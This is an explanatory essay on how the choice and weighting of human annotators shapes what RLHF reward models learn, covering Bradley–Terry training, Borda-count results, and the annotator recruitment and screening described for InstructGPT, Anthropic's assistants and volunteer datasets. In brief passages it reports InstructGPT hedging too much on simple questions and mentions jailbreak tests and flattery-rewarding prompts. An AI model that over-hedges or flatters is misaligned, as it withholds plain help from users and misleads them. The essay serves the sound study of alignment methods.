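# How the choice of annotators shapes what a reward model learns

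## What is an annotator pool, and how does it enter a reward model?

An annotator pool is the group of people whose judgements are used to train an AI system. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, annotators usually read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model on those choices. The reward model takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number that stands in for how much people would like the answer.

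The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. After its first stage of training, a language model can only continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows such a model completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then drifting into executive orders, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model that had also gone through the later stages of training answered in two sentences and stopped. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the recipe that became standard, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models.

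AI systems now produce much of the feedback that is used alongside human comparisons, and developers also train models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Lambert reports that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. But even human labels can be biased, because a pool that represents one group's preferences well may represent another's poorly.

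### One comparison from start to finish

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a real example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

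Zuma left office in 2018, so the chosen answer is right, but the choice could also reflect a preference for full sentences or for hedging. An annotator who dislikes hedging would probably have picked the same answer. The training record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It has no field for the reason and, in its standard form, no field for who made the choice.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model (the base model), remove the last layer, which predicts words, and put in a small layer that outputs one number. At first the numbers mean nothing. Training ties them to people's choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

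$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, and $r$ the score. The probability that an annotator prefers one answer depends only on how much higher its score is than the other's. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the answer leads by 1, and 88% when it leads by 2. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

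Training then adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each comparison it incurs a loss, a penalty that shrinks as the chosen answer pulls ahead:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the model starts by scoring the Zuma answer two points above the Ramaphosa answer, the loss is 2.13. At equal scores it is 0.69, and with the Ramaphosa answer two points ahead it is 0.13. An optimiser gradually adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all comparisons. The model uses the same weights to score every answer, so raising the score of the Ramaphosa answer also tends to raise the scores of answers that resemble it, whether in correctness, length or caution. One person's choice about South Africa therefore affects the scores of answers that the person never saw.

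Now put one pair of answers to a hundred people, and let 73 of them choose the same one. If the two scores can move freely, the loss is smallest at a gap of about 1, where the formula gives back 73%. A different hundred people who split evenly would produce a gap of zero. (With many answers and many annotators the outcome resembles an old voting rule, the Borda count.)

In the last stage the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers add a penalty so that the model does not wander too far from where it began:

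$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the model at the start. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much their probabilities of giving each answer differ, and $\tau$ sets how strongly training penalises that difference. At the exact optimum, a lead of $\Delta$ points multiplies the odds of the better-scored answer by $e^{\Delta/\tau}$. Suppose again that the lead is 1, and that the model was at first equally likely to give either answer. With $\tau = 1$, it ends up giving the favoured answer 73% of the time, which matches the share of the pool that preferred it. With $\tau = 0.1$, the odds become about 22,000 to one, and the model almost never gives the answer that 27% of the pool preferred. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn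 in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, through this amplification, errors in combining people's views that look minor in the scores can become large in the finished model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry form, so the annotator pool also affects what the language model learns.

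### Population, frame, sample, pool

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out in *Position* that few AI researchers are trained in data collection, and they recommend survey methodology, the discipline that studies it. The terms used in survey methodology apply well to annotators.

Suppose a town library wants to know whether adults in the town would like it to open on Sundays. Those adults are the target population, which Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* defines as the units about which somebody wants information. The library has no list of all of them, so it uses its list of cardholders' email addresses as a sampling frame. It emails 500 cardholders, and 200 reply.

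| Term | Library survey | Training a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | All adults in the town | The people whose preferences the labels should represent, if the developer names any |
| Sampling frame | The email list of card-holders | The members of a crowdwork platform, or a contractor's roster |
| Sample | The 500 people who get the email | The people whom the developer invites or tries out |
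| Pool | The 200 whose replies count | The people whose labels enter the training data |

Suppose 40% of the town's adults hold a card, and 70% of card-holders want Sunday opening but only 30% of other adults do. Then 46% of all adults want it, which is a minority. Because the survey's frame contains only card-holders, the result will be near 70% even if everyone who gets the email replies, and emailing 5,000 people instead of 500 will only bring it closer to 70%. Statisticians call the quantity a study sets out to estimate the estimand, which here is the 46% for the whole town. Non-response can push the result further off, since people who care about Sundays may be quicker to reply.

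Theoretical work on RLHF often starts by assuming that annotators are drawn at random from a target population. Halpern and colleagues define the preference for one answer over another as the probability that an annotator drawn this way prefers it. They add that a reward model has to generalise to new answers, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population of users. Actual recruitment is very different from a random draw. OpenAI hired contractors as annotators for InstructGPT and selected them with a test. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and do not claim that this group is the right source of preferences.

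### Where the pool enters

The pool affects the training data through who labels, how many labels each person gives, which prompts they write, what instructions they get, whom the developer screens out, and how the developer combines conflicting labels.

Recruitment is the most obvious way to shape an annotator pool. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists the decisions involved: how many annotators to hire, what qualifications to require, and whether to draw them at random or make them representative of the public. OpenAI hired about 40 for InstructGPT, keeping the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this team does not represent the people who would use the models. Lambert says it is still an open question how many people it takes to represent a given population.

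The loss adds up comparisons regardless of who made them, so an annotator who labels a thousand pairs has a thousand times the weight of one who labels a single pair. The InstructGPT annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so one person's ranking for one prompt yields 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI weighted the loss so that a prompt with nine answers would not count for more than a prompt with four, but the formula doesn't correct for how many comparisons each annotator contributes. The comparison data covered 33,000 training prompts, which is more than 800 per person if divided evenly among 40 contractors.

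The people who write the prompts also shape the data, because their prompts determine what annotators can disagree about. An annotator pool's strong views on abortion, for example, will hardly affect the data if no prompt touches on the subject. OpenAI's contractors wrote the earliest prompts because customers seldom sent the kind of instruction the project needed. Most later prompts came from customers, with a limit of 200 per user. For most of the project, those customers came from a waiting list that started with OpenAI's own employees. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since they might reward flattery.

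Instructions can make the same people give different labels. OpenAI told the InstructGPT annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness during the final evaluation. It also asked them to reward epistemic humility. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the finished model hedged too much on simple questions, which is plausible, though they did not test it. Wording can also change what annotators think they are being asked to judge. Coyne contrasts "Which best fits company policy?" with a question about whether most people would find an answer offensive. The layout of the form also matters, since some forms allow a tie while others force a choice by using a scale with no midpoint.

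Screening removes people after recruitment, and the criteria can be quite different. OpenAI tested how well applicants handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. *PLLuM* (2025), which covers a family of Polish language models, describes a trial round of 100 samples that experts had already labeled. Only annotators who agreed with the experts often enough could continue. Prompts on controversial or toxic topics went only to annotators affiliated with NASK, a Polish research institute, so the pool was even narrower on the subjects where people differ most.

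A developer can also screen annotators for consistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried this on RLHF data. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors would mostly cancel in an average, but these leaned in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such responses were never preferences. If they are right, the filter improves the data, but it also changes whose answers count, and the two effects can't be separated by looking only at the filtered labels.

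The last step is merging the annotators' labels. Any two InstructGPT annotators disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, but most comparisons had only one labeler, to save money, so the data seldom show which prompts people disagreed on. Halpern and colleagues report that when several people label the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. A 51 to 49 split then produces the same training label as a 99 to 1 split. Developers can instead keep the proportions, so that the reward model learns a small gap between the two responses' scores from a close vote and a large gap from a lopsided one.

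### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Researchers can measure how much the pool determines what a reward model learns by changing the annotators, holding the prompts, instructions and base model fixed, and seeing how much the scores change. This measurement alone is not enough to establish what a change in scores implies about what the model learned.

Coyne separates three roles that annotators might play, and a change in scores between pools means something different under each. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, so a change in scores suggests that some annotators are not reproducing that judgement accurately. They may instead supply evidence about a fact. A pool that had missed the news since 2018 would have taught the reward model to prefer "Jacob Zuma", but the presidency of South Africa doesn't depend on who does the labelling.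 Or they may have some authority to decide, as representatives of a wider public. Sunday opening is closer to this last case. If the library ought to do what the town's adults want, a town whose adults want something different should get a different answer, and neither town is mistaken.

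## What does a reward model learn when annotators disagree?

Suppose two groups of annotators, G and H, read the same three answers to a request. Everyone in G ranks them A, B, C, from best to worst, and everyone in H ranks them B, C, A. Both groups know the same facts and follow the same instructions, but they want different things. A reward model gives each answer only one score, so training on the mixed labels has to settle the disagreement somehow.

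It is easiest to start with A and B alone. Let $p$ be the share of the labels that comes from group G. All of G's labels favour A and all of H's favour B, so the loss is smallest when

$$r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A leads by 0.41 when 60% of the labels come from G and by 1.39 when 80% do. The size of the lead measures only how the labels split, not how strongly anyone feels about A. The scores would be the same whether the people in H barely mind A or find it offensive.

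Tuning the language model then exaggerates the split. Halpern and colleagues define tilt strength as the inverse of the penalty weight $\tau$. If the tilt strength is 3 and the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, it ends up giving A 77% of the time when $p$ is 0.6, and 98% when $p$ is 0.8.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

With three or more answers, the outcome depends on each answer's Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century.

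Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for a single prompt, under two idealised assumptions. The first is that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and so knows exactly what share of annotators prefers each answer to every other. The second is that each answer's score can be set independently of the others. Under these assumptions, Bradley–Terry training ranks the answers exactly by their Borda scores.

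The proof is short. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws answers to compare, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the probability that a random annotator prefers $y$ to $z$. The average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

Its derivative with respect to the score of one answer $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big]$$

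At the lowest point of the loss this derivative is zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

The left side is the Borda score of $y$, the share of its comparisons that it wins. The right side is the share that the reward model predicts it will win. Every answer faces the same mix of opponents, so the right side depends only on $r(y)$ and rises with it. Therefore, one answer has a higher reward score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

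The equation also shows what training gives up. It matches each answer's average win rate, but it can get individual match-ups badly wrong.

Ernst Zermelo used the same equation in 1929 to rate players in tournaments. He and several people who later rediscovered the equation assumed that the formula now named after Bradley and Terry accurately described the results. The theorem holds without this assumption, so it applies to a pool of people with conflicting tastes.

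*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the theorem for RLHF. It defines hidden context as anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is one example, and the day of the week or a particular annotator's instructions could be others. Whatever the hidden context is, the learned scores follow the Borda count averaged over it. This version of the theorem adds a small penalty on large scores, because otherwise the gap between two answers' scores would grow forever if everybody preferred the same answer.

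They also show that each annotator's contribution to an answer's Borda score is the fraction of answers that it beats in that person's ranking, regardless of how far it beats them. Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid this, since Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO also follows the Borda count.

### The same opinions, a different winner

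If the developer brings back answer C and compares all three pairs equally often, A's Borda score is $p$, because A beats both B and C in G's labels and loses to both in H's. B always beats C, but beats A only in H's labels. C beats only A, and only in H's labels.

| Answer | Borda score | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | p | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 1 − p/2 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | (1 − p)/2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

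The reward model scores A above B only when $p$ exceeds 2/3. At $p = 0.6$, the best-fitting scores put B 0.31 points ahead, although annotators choose A over B 60% of the time. The model therefore predicts that A will beat B 42% of the time and C 78% of the time, when the true figure is 60% for both. These errors cancel, so its average predicted win rate for A is correct.

At $p = 0.8$, A gets the higher reward. With a tilt strength of 3 and an even start, the language model goes from giving B 71% of the time to giving A 89% of the time, even though nobody in either group has changed their mind.

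Whether B's win at 60% is a fault depends on what one wants from the rule. B is everybody's first or second choice, while A is last in 40% of the labels. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and report the classic complaint that it favours bland answers. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the complaint with an example in which one third of people strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. The medium summary has the lowest average score but the highest Borda score. It wins only about 50.3% of its comparisons, while each of the others wins 49.8%, so the effect would be noticeable only after quite aggressive tuning.

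Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also benefit from labelling tactically under Borda. At $p = 0.6$, the members of G can get the result they want by pretending to prefer C to B. B's score then falls from 0.70 to 0.40, C's rises to 0.50, and A wins with 0.60. The labels alone would not reveal the tactic, because a group that sincerely ranked the answers A, C, B would produce the same labels.

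### Labels count, not people

The theorem is about a random annotator, but each label counts equally in the loss regardless of who made it, so $p$ in the example is the share of labels, not of annotators.

Suppose half the people in the pool belong to G and half to H. If everyone labels the same number of pairs, $p$ is 0.5 and B wins comfortably. If each member of G labels four times as many pairs as each member of H, then $p = 4/(4+1) = 0.8$ and A wins. Even if G makes up only 40% of the people, it can pass the tipping point if each of its members labels a little more than three times as many pairs as each member of H.

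A developer who counts only the annotators on each side would report an even split in the first case and could not explain why A won. Annotators who submit more labels have more influence on the reward model, which a headcount doesn't show. A developer can remove this effect by giving each annotator's labels the same total weight, but that requires a record of who made each label, which the standard training format leaves out.

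The example also assumes that G supplies the same share of labels for every pair. If, for example, members of G avoided comparisons involving C, a single $p$ would no longer describe the data.

### Taking a majority vote first

Halpern and colleagues explain that when developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, the resulting ranking follows the Copeland rule instead of the Borda count. The Copeland rule ranks each answer by how many other answers it beats in a head-to-head majority vote.

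Under majority voting, the tipping point in the example moves from 2/3 to 1/2. A wins a majority against both B and C and comes first when $p$ is just above 1/2, but loses to both and comes last when $p$ is just below it. Under Borda, A rises more gradually, from last to second place when $p$ passes 1/3 and then to first at 2/3. Majority voting therefore makes the result much more sensitive to the make-up of an evenly divided pool, where replacing a few annotators could move A from last place to first.

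That calculation assumes that enough annotators judge each pair for the vote to reflect the whole pool. A small panel can give a different result. Suppose three random annotators vote each time a pair comes up, and $p$ is 0.6. G's side then wins 65% of the votes between A and B, just short of two thirds, so B stays narrowly ahead. With five annotators per vote, G's side wins 68% and A comes first. Panel size therefore decides the winner here, even though it looks like a matter of quality control.

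Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when each pair has only one label. But the majority on each pair is then only one person's choice. If the developer in the example collected a single label for each of the three pairs at $p = 0.6$, the labels would put B first 40% of the time and A first 36% of the time. The other 24% of the time, they would form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

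### The other answers matter too

The tipping point of 2/3 depends on how often C turns up. If $c$ is the share of C among the answers that the developer draws for comparison, A overtakes B at

$$p = \frac{1+c}{2}$$

A needs 55% of the labels to rank above B when C makes up a tenth of the draws, and 75% when C makes up half. Nobody ranks C first, but each extra comparison with C helps B, because B always beats C and A only sometimes does. The share A needs depends on how often C is drawn even with unlimited labels.

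For language models, the program that writes the candidate answers also affects what the reward model learns. These programs often produce many versions of one answer that differ only in wording. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that adding near-copies of an answer can change the scores of unrelated answers. The proposed remedy gives less weight to answers in crowded regions. Someone still has to define how close two answers must be to count as near-copies.

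Shirali and colleagues checked how often this might matter with real opinions. They took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, treated the response options as competing answers, and estimated how much different groups liked each one. For 306 questions, about 20%, they could change the Borda ranking by changing how often each option appeared in comparisons. The top option changed for 136 of these. On a question about buying an electric car, "not too likely" ranked first under Borda, although it was only the second or third choice of every political group. A fairly small change in the mix of comparisons moved it out of first place. Survey options are a rough stand-in for chatbot answers, so the 20% should not be read as an estimate for reward models, but it suggests that the effect can occur without contrived examples.

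The winning answer can therefore change even when the annotators stay the same. To isolate the effect of the annotator pool, an experiment must also hold the candidate answers fixed.

### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

Many researchers would prefer to rank answers by average utility, which means measuring how much each person likes each answer and averaging over people. Shirali and colleagues' argument for this starts from the fact that comparisons never determine the zero point of anyone's scale. Only a weighted sum of people's scores, up to a constant, gives a ranking that doesn't depend on those zero points, and equal weights make the sum an average.

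Ordinary labels may not reveal the annotators' average score for an answer. In an appendix example from Shirali and colleagues, nine people in ten score a second answer half a point above the first. The tenth finds it offensive and scores it 10.5 points lower than the first. The second answer is worse by 0.6 points on average, but it still wins 56% of the labels if everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

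If everyone in another population preferred the second answer by 0.24 points, they would also choose it 56% of the time. With only these two answers and no record of who chose what, you couldn't tell from even a million labels which population they came from. Yet the average preference favors the first answer in the original population and the second answer in this one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this can happen when annotators always pick the answer they like better. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any preference model in which the probability of a choice varies continuously with the difference in scores. They show that with at least two answers and two types of user, no algorithm working from anonymous labels is guaranteed to beat chance by any fixed margin, in every possible population, at ranking the answers by average score. The result covers algorithms for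 which the number of labels needed may depend on the average scores and the margin over chance, but not on how opinions are spread around the average.

One of their proofs starts with any population and adds more and more indifferent people, while making the original members feel proportionally more strongly. The average stays the same, but the labels approach coin flips. An algorithm would have to recover the right order from nearly pure noise, whatever that order is.

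This result rules out a guarantee of recovering the average order from anonymous labels, but the order may still be recoverable for some real populations. The result also concerns only the average, and anonymous labels are enough to recover the Borda order. Shirali and colleagues separately prove that a very broad class of standard statistical methods cannot reliably estimate from anonymous labels how widely people differ about a pair, so the labels also don't show where the average is most in doubt.

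Some of the problem goes away under the right assumptions. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order and the average order agree when people's departures from the average behave like independent random noise with the same distribution for every answer. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) makes a weaker assumption, that opinions lie symmetrically around the average. In each pair, the answer that most labels favour is then also the one with the higher average score. A training loss that counts only which answer wins can then recover the average order, though the standard loss may still miss it. Symmetry fails in the example with the offended tenth, which is the sort of case people worry about most.

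Aouad and colleagues also calculate who loses influence under standard training. In a simplified model where scores are linear in an answer's features and the features follow a bell curve, training produces a weighted average of people's preferences. The weights depend on how uncertain each person's choices are, so someone who is almost sure of every choice counts for almost nothing. In another of their examples, 70% of people mildly favour one answer, and it wins however strongly the other 30% oppose it.

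Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst-case loss as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a trained model delivers. When RLHF has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, this ratio grows at least in proportion to how sharply people's choices follow their preferences. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially or have no limit, depending on how the developer samples the pairs. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they are weak evidence about a typical one.

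Collecting more information about each judgment would help more than collecting more judgments of the same kind. Shirali and colleagues show that linking pairs of labels made by the same person is enough for an approximate correction. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* proves that rankings of three or more answers make the hidden preferences identifiable. OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators ranked answers this way, but the training procedure then split the rankings into pairs. Response times are also informative, because people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives a method that recovers the average preference from choices and response times, if preferences are linear in the answers' features.

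### Where real reward models depart from the theorem

A reward model cannot set each answer's score independently because its weights are shared across answers, and most of the pairs it scores in use were never labelled. Halpern and colleagues report a result that Ge and colleagues proved for models that compute scores as a linear function of fixed features: the trained model can rank two answers the wrong way round even when every annotator prefers the same one. This cannot happen under the Borda count. It can happen in a reward model because a single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and more numerous or more influential comparisons can outweigh the unanimous one. The proof shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common.

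Dong and colleagues study the representation, the list of numbers into which the base model turns an answer before the last layer scores it. Two answers with the same representation must get the same score, even if people prefer one to the other. A richer representation can fix that, but no set of scores can reproduce preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a third group in the example ranks the answers C, A, B, and all three groups supply equally many labels. Then A is preferred to B in two thirds of the labels for that pair, and so are B to C and C to A. The theorem still holds, but all three Borda scores are equal, so the reward model predicts an even split on every pair when the true split is two to one.

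Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error is the sum of these two parts, one from answers it cannot distinguish and one from preferences that no scores can fit. In their tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. What a reward model learns from annotators who disagree therefore depends partly on its architecture.

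Some of the expected blending shows up in practice. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset in which some labels favor helpfulness and others favor avoiding harm. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, the one trained only on harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time, and the one trained on both did so 25% of the time. The annotators' instructions differed between the two sets of labels, though the annotators themselves may not have, and the reward model was given no information about either.

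The size of the score gaps doesn't reliably reflect how much annotators disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used two datasets with several labels per pair, in which annotators clearly disagreed on 39% and 24% of the pairs. They traced most of the disagreements to things like length, format and unclear requests, not mistakes. With free scores, the gaps would have reflected those disagreements, but their Bradley–Terry models gave divided pairs gaps much like those of agreed pairs, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority's choice.

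A reward model can score one answer clearly higher even when annotators are evenly split. A likely reason is that the model uses the same weights for every request, though Zhang and colleagues did not isolate the cause. If most labels across a dataset favour longer answers, for example, the model can learn to score longer answers clearly higher everywhere, including on requests where people disagree. A developer who wants to know how divided the annotators were on a particular pair would do better to keep their separate labels than to look at the scores.

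## Who is hired to label, and how are they chosen?

Most public information about annotators comes from papers published between 2020 and 2024, often from a voluntary survey in an appendix. The surveys are small and developers asked different questions, so their results are hard to compare. It is fairly clear, though, that the make-up of an annotator pool depends heavily on the recruitment channel (the platform, contractor or website through which people arrive).

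### Contractors and crowdworkers

OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Of the 40 or so contractors, 19 answered a demographic survey. Ouyang and colleagues report that 22% of respondents (about four people) were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The results don't cover politics, religion or income.

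Ten of the 19 contractors identified as Southeast Asian, but the only Southeast Asian nationality in the results is Filipino. The form had no South Asian option, so the Bangladeshi and Indian contractors probably chose "Southeast Asian" as the closest match.

The demographics of OpenAI's labellers had been different two years earlier. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper on training models to write summaries, describes the 21 labellers it surveyed as more likely to be White and American. For InstructGPT, at least, OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so it did not choose nationalities directly and instead asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

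Anthropic recruited annotators mainly through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small online tasks for a fee per task. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two groups of annotators. About 30 "select" workers, roughly half from MTurk and half from Upwork, got regular, high-priority work. A wider group of MTurk workers mostly did red-teaming, trying to provoke harmful answers from a model. Anthropic took only MTurk workers based in the United States because spot checks had suggested that the general and international workforce produced work of considerably lower quality, though nobody tested this systematically.

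*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) gives figures for 324 red-teamers whom Anthropic recruited in the same way. They were similar in ethnicity to the US population (79% White, compared with 75.8% in the census figures) but twice as likely to have a college degree (66% compared with 32.9%). About 50 of them produced about 80% of the attacks.

Other laboratories recruited from different groups. DeepMind's raters for Sparrow, a chatbot it built in 2022, all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, according to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). The survey of InstructGPT's labelers from the same year lists no British respondents. Google's workers for its LaMDA chatbot were disproportionately aged 25 to 34, which *LaMDA* (2022) attributes to how Google recruited them.

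### Volunteers and visitors

Some annotators are volunteers rather than hires. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote, rated and ranked messages so that researchers outside the big companies would have feedback data too. Of the 270 volunteers (2%) who answered a survey announced on the project's Discord server, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. The researchers acknowledge that active members were more likely to reply. This may matter less than it seems, since a small number of very active users contributed a large part of the data.

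Cohere, a Canadian AI company, ran a volunteer project called Aya to collect training examples in many languages. *Aya Dataset* (2024) reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries, a far broader pool than any of the paid ones. The largest group, 346 people, was in India. But the median language had only 15 annotators, and in 12 languages the five most active people contributed everything. Zulu and Sindhi each depended on one volunteer. Another volunteer, who did not realise that a prompt should contain a request, made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic.

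Aya's volunteers wrote, edited and rated examples instead of choosing between two answers, so their work is not standard training data for a reward model. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that Cohere paid professional annotators in seven languages to choose between pairs of answers when it evaluated its finished model.

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, with roughly three quarters of the conversations in English. Visitors did not have to register, so there are no figures on their age, nationality or education. Chiang and colleagues expected most to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. The site exists mainly to rank models, but its operators have released some of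 the votes, which developers can use to train reward models.

| Pool | Channel | People | Survey replies | Reported make-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Upwork, Scale AI | About 40 | 19 | 44% Filipino or Bangladeshi; 74% under 35 |
| Anthropic, wider group | MTurk, US only | Not given | 115 | 82% White; 64% with a degree |
| Anthropic, select group | MTurk and Upwork | About 30 | 28 | 68% White; 71% with a degree |
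| OpenAssistant | Open call for volunteers | Over 13,500 | 270 | 89% male; median age 26 |
| Aya | Open call for volunteers | 2,997 registered | – | 119 countries of residence |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a website | Over 90,000 | None | None |

### Screening can change the balance of opinion

OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT labelers had a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers, both for flagging sensitive passages and for ranking answers. The researchers also graded candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7.

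A test like this removes careless people, but it can also remove careful people with different tastes. Suppose that half the applicants share the researchers' tastes and agree with them on 80% of comparisons, while the rest agree on 70%. If the test has 50 comparisons and a strict cutoff of 75%, about 81% of the like-minded applicants pass and only 22% of the others do, so 79% of those who pass are like-minded. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, raising group G's share of the labels from 50% to 79% would have put A first instead of B. OpenAI's actual cutoff was soft and only one of several criteria, so the size of the shift for InstructGPT is unknown.

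The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, so Ouyang and colleagues count their own preferences among those the model learned. Coyne takes this as a sign that the annotators' job was to extend the researchers' judgement.

OpenAI also hired a separate group of annotators from the same vendors without a screening test. Its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened annotators. By this measure, screening did not produce a more uniform group, though these figures do not show how often either group agreed with the researchers.

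Anthropic identified its most prolific MTurk workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, rather than filtering by agreement. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They hoped that a more diverse dataset and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked one.

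Anthropic measured agreement only afterwards. On about 320 comparisons, its researchers and its crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mistakenly give this figure as the rate of agreement among Anthropic's annotators. If the two companies' comparisons were equally hard, which is doubtful, Anthropic's average annotator would have fallen below OpenAI's cutoff.

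Bai and colleagues also found that their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from the crowdworkers. One plausible reason is that training on many people's labels averages out some individual mistakes. Bai and colleagues suspected that the 320 comparisons were a poor sample, so I would not rely much on this result.

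Choosing annotators for their writing can also change the make-up of the pool. In Anthropic's wider group, 16% of survey respondents were 55 or older, while the select group had nobody that old. Half the select group came through Upwork, which may explain part of the difference. The select group was also small, with 28 people, so each person counts for 3.6%.

### Traces of the recruitment channel

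The way a hiring channel pays people affects how much each person's choices count. Anthropic's select workers came from MTurk and Upwork in similar numbers, but the MTurk workers produced 80 to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week, or roughly four to six times as many per person on average. MTurk workers were paid per task, which rewarded quick conversations, while Upwork made it easy to pay by the hour. In the earlier example, a ratio of four to one was enough to change the winning answer.

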